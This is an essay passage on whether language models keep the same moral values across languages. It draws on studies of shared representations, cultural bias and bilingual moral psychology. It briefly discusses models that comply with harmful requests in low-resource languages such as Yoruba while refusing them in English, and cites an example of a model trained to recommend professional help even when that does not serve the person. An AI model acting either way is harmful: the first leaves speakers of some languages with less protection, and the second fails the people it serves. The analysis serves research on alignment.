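### Do shared concepts make shared values likely?

One reason to expect shared values is that texts in all languages describe the same world. A model that learns from them should form similar concepts in each language, which makes it easier to have the same values in each. Huh, Cheung and colleagues take the idea about concepts furthest in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argue that as neural networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They expect this because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks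 are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also prove a version of this for an idealised world. Certain learning methods represent two things as more similar the more often they occur together, relative to chance:

similarity(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

If two sources describe the same events one to one, these probabilities and similarities are the same in both, so "flower" and "bee" should end up as close together as the French "fleur" and "abeille".

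The argument is weaker for values. Suppose the words for "debt" and "shame" each appear in 1% of passages in two languages. In one language they appear together in 0.1% of passages, ten times as often as chance predicts, so the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3. In the other they appear together in 0.01%, as chance predicts, so the logarithm is 0. A learner would connect debt with shame in only one language, although both describe the same debts. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that networks can't converge if they have access to different information. Their example is that an image can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech.

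The evidence for convergence is also disputed. Huh and colleagues took captioned images and compared each image's nearest neighbours in an image model with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The overlap was greater for more capable language models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairs to see how much similarity arises by chance. They found that larger networks score higher by chance on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. After they corrected for this, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one such measure, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items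 are close together, but not on the distances between them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they searched 15 million items instead of 1,024. With more items to choose from, an image model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with others about the same make. They conclude that the models share broad categories but not finer structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the studies use tests of different strictness. The ten nearest neighbours cover a smaller region as the collection grows, which explains at least part of the fall. They consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that some of the similarity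 may be spurious correlation and not a sign that the networks represent the same things.

A model's values could also share a broad structure across languages but differ in the finer details. For example, the model could group lies to a dying parent together in every language, but judge them worse than causing distress in some languages and not in others. The Platonic evidence is also about separate networks, mostly for images and text, so it bears only indirectly on different languages within one model.

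In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly. They computed directions for seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and deontology (duty-based ethics), in 16 languages, and used them to pick which of two texts fitted each concept. Even in the smallest model, with 560 million parameters, the directions picked correctly at least 65% of the time in every language known to be in its training data, where guessing would give 50%. But in the largest model of the same family, the directions for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, its four least represented languages, were the least similar to those for other languages.

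All the texts were machine translations from English. The results therefore show that models can recognise the concept of fairness in an English dataset when it is translated into Swahili, but not that they would learn the same concept from texts originally written in Swahili. The study notes that some cultures understand duty more as individual responsibility and others more as social obligation.

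### Does a space shaped by English carry English-speaking norms?

If a model's shared concepts come mostly from English text, they may bring the moral assumptions of English speakers into other languages. Lee and colleagues criticise methods that train models to reason in other languages as they do in English. Such methods assume that good reasoning has the same structure in every language. Lee and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for moral decisions, because cultures apply different moral frameworks.

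Models made in China provide a useful test. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models, in Chinese and English. One survey has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce can be justified. They compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

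Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first removed each respondent's general tendency to rate high or low. Ratings of 5, 4 and 3 then count as the same pattern as 4, 3 and 2. The researchers compared these patterns by cosine similarity.

The models, wherever they were developed, answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher. Using the language of the participants' country raised similarity by only 0.04. A few topics explain much of the gap in this survey. For example, the models and the Americans considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

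This suggests that a model's values can be fairly stable across languages and still fail the condition about their origin. It doesn't show that an English-centred internal space is the cause. Haslett and colleagues only speculate about other causes, such as the amount of English text on the web, training on the output of American models and the widespread goal of making models harmless.

National averages are also a crude standard. In the survey of moral concerns, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. A model's answers opposing corporal punishment also match the views of many people outside the United States.

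*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) leaves open whether models' moral sensitivities come from large-scale pretraining in general or from the culture of the main training language. Comparing models trained mainly on different languages would help answer this. Harrasse and colleagues showed that small models can form a shared space without any English, so sharing concepts doesn't in itself require English norms. But nobody has tested what values such a model would learn.

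### Is refusal only a trained habit?

A more sceptical view is that refusal is weak evidence of a model's values. Safety training rewards a model for refusing, whatever the reason. A model that declines to write the doctor's letter may have learned only to refuse requests of this kind. On this view, a missing refusal in Yoruba means that a habit didn't transfer, and even a model that refused reliably in every language might give no weight to the father's wishes.

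This is a good reason not to treat refusal rates as a measure of values, but habits and values may be hard to separate in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, gives the example of a model trained to always recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person. Such a model might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document, says models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways.

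Anthropic is explaining its approach here and does not report an experiment. One could test the idea by training a model to refuse harmful requests in English, then giving it moral dilemmas that call for no refusal. If its judgements changed both in English and in other languages, the training would have affected more than its habit of refusing.

### Which values should stay the same?

A model shouldn't help forge a doctor's letter in any language, but its advice on how to tell a dying father the truth could reasonably depend on the family. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes issues of consensus, which have a broadly accepted legal, scientific or ethical standard, from issues of pluralism, where the answer depends on people's beliefs or outlook. Either kind can be global or regional, depending on whether the issue still matters outside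 its original cultural setting.

Their standards for a good answer differ accordingly. On a consensus issue, the answer should keep to the accepted standard, make no excuses for wrongdoing and not hide a bias by leaving out information. On a pluralism issue, it should respect local laws and sensitivities, cover the main viewpoints and not push one side.

It is hard to decide which issues belong in which group. Chen and colleagues mention that people may see LGBT issues as a matter of individual rights in the United States and as a violation of traditional morality in many Arab countries. The distinction between pluralism and consensus issues clarifies this disagreement but can't resolve it. Treating LGBT issues as a pluralism issue means respecting local law, even where the law punishes a minority, while treating them as a consensus issue means choosing a standard that many people reject.

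Chen and colleagues also built a test with 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Native speakers labelled each answer as appropriate or inappropriate, and ten leading models judged the same answers. The models matched the labels 69% to 76% of the time when given only a general definition, and 74% to 83% when given the detailed standards. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate model with the detailed standards, but its accuracy ranged from 74% in Vietnamese to 89% in Arabic. The questions differ between languages, so this range doesn't isolate the effect of language.

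Some errors came from the distinction itself, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated balance as necessary on topics that had a broad consensus in the culture concerned. However, the test measures how well models apply a set of standards, and a model could apply them well without following them in its own advice.

Developers make a similar distinction in their published policies. In its constitution, Anthropic sets a few limits that hold in every context, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Beyond these, it wants Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to answer most moral questions with relevant context, including laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, but to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

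Even where values should vary, they should vary with the person's situation and not with the language. A test would state the person's country and circumstances and change only the language. A woman in Lagos should get the same advice in English and Yoruba, though it might differ from the advice for a woman in Oslo.

### What bilingual people suggest about consistency

People aren't perfectly consistent across languages either. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, a 2014 study that Li and colleagues cite, Albert Costa and colleagues asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. In one experiment, 18% said yes in their native language and 44% in a foreign one. When they only had to flip a switch to divert the trolley towards one man, about 80% said yes in either language. Poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the difference, since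 it should have affected both dilemmas.

Later experiments also found the effect, but researchers disagree about its cause. Janet Geipel and colleagues found in 2015 that weaker emotions didn't explain it, and suggested that social and moral norms come to mind less easily in a foreign language. Sayuri Hayakawa and colleagues reported in 2017 that using a foreign language weakened people's commitment to rules such as the ban on killing, without making them care more about the number of lives saved. They attributed this to weaker emotional reactions.

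It seems more natural to say that a bilingual person has one set of values and applies it somewhat differently in a foreign language, and few people would conclude that the person has two sets. If Hayakawa and colleagues are right that the weight people give a moral rule changes with the language, then requiring equal weights in every language would imply that many bilingual people have no single set of values. That standard seems too strict for people, and probably for models too.

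The comparison has limits. People in these experiments usually learned the foreign language later in life, often at school, while a model learns all its languages from text and has no emotional childhood memories in any of them. A model's inconsistency also affects far more people, because if it tends to answer harmful requests in Yoruba, everyone who uses it in Yoruba gets less protection.

How consistent a model should be across languages could therefore depend on the stakes. A model that helps with a forgery or a violent crime in one language and refuses in another has a serious fault, even if people are inconsistent too. A small difference between languages matters much less on a contested question like the footbridge dilemma.
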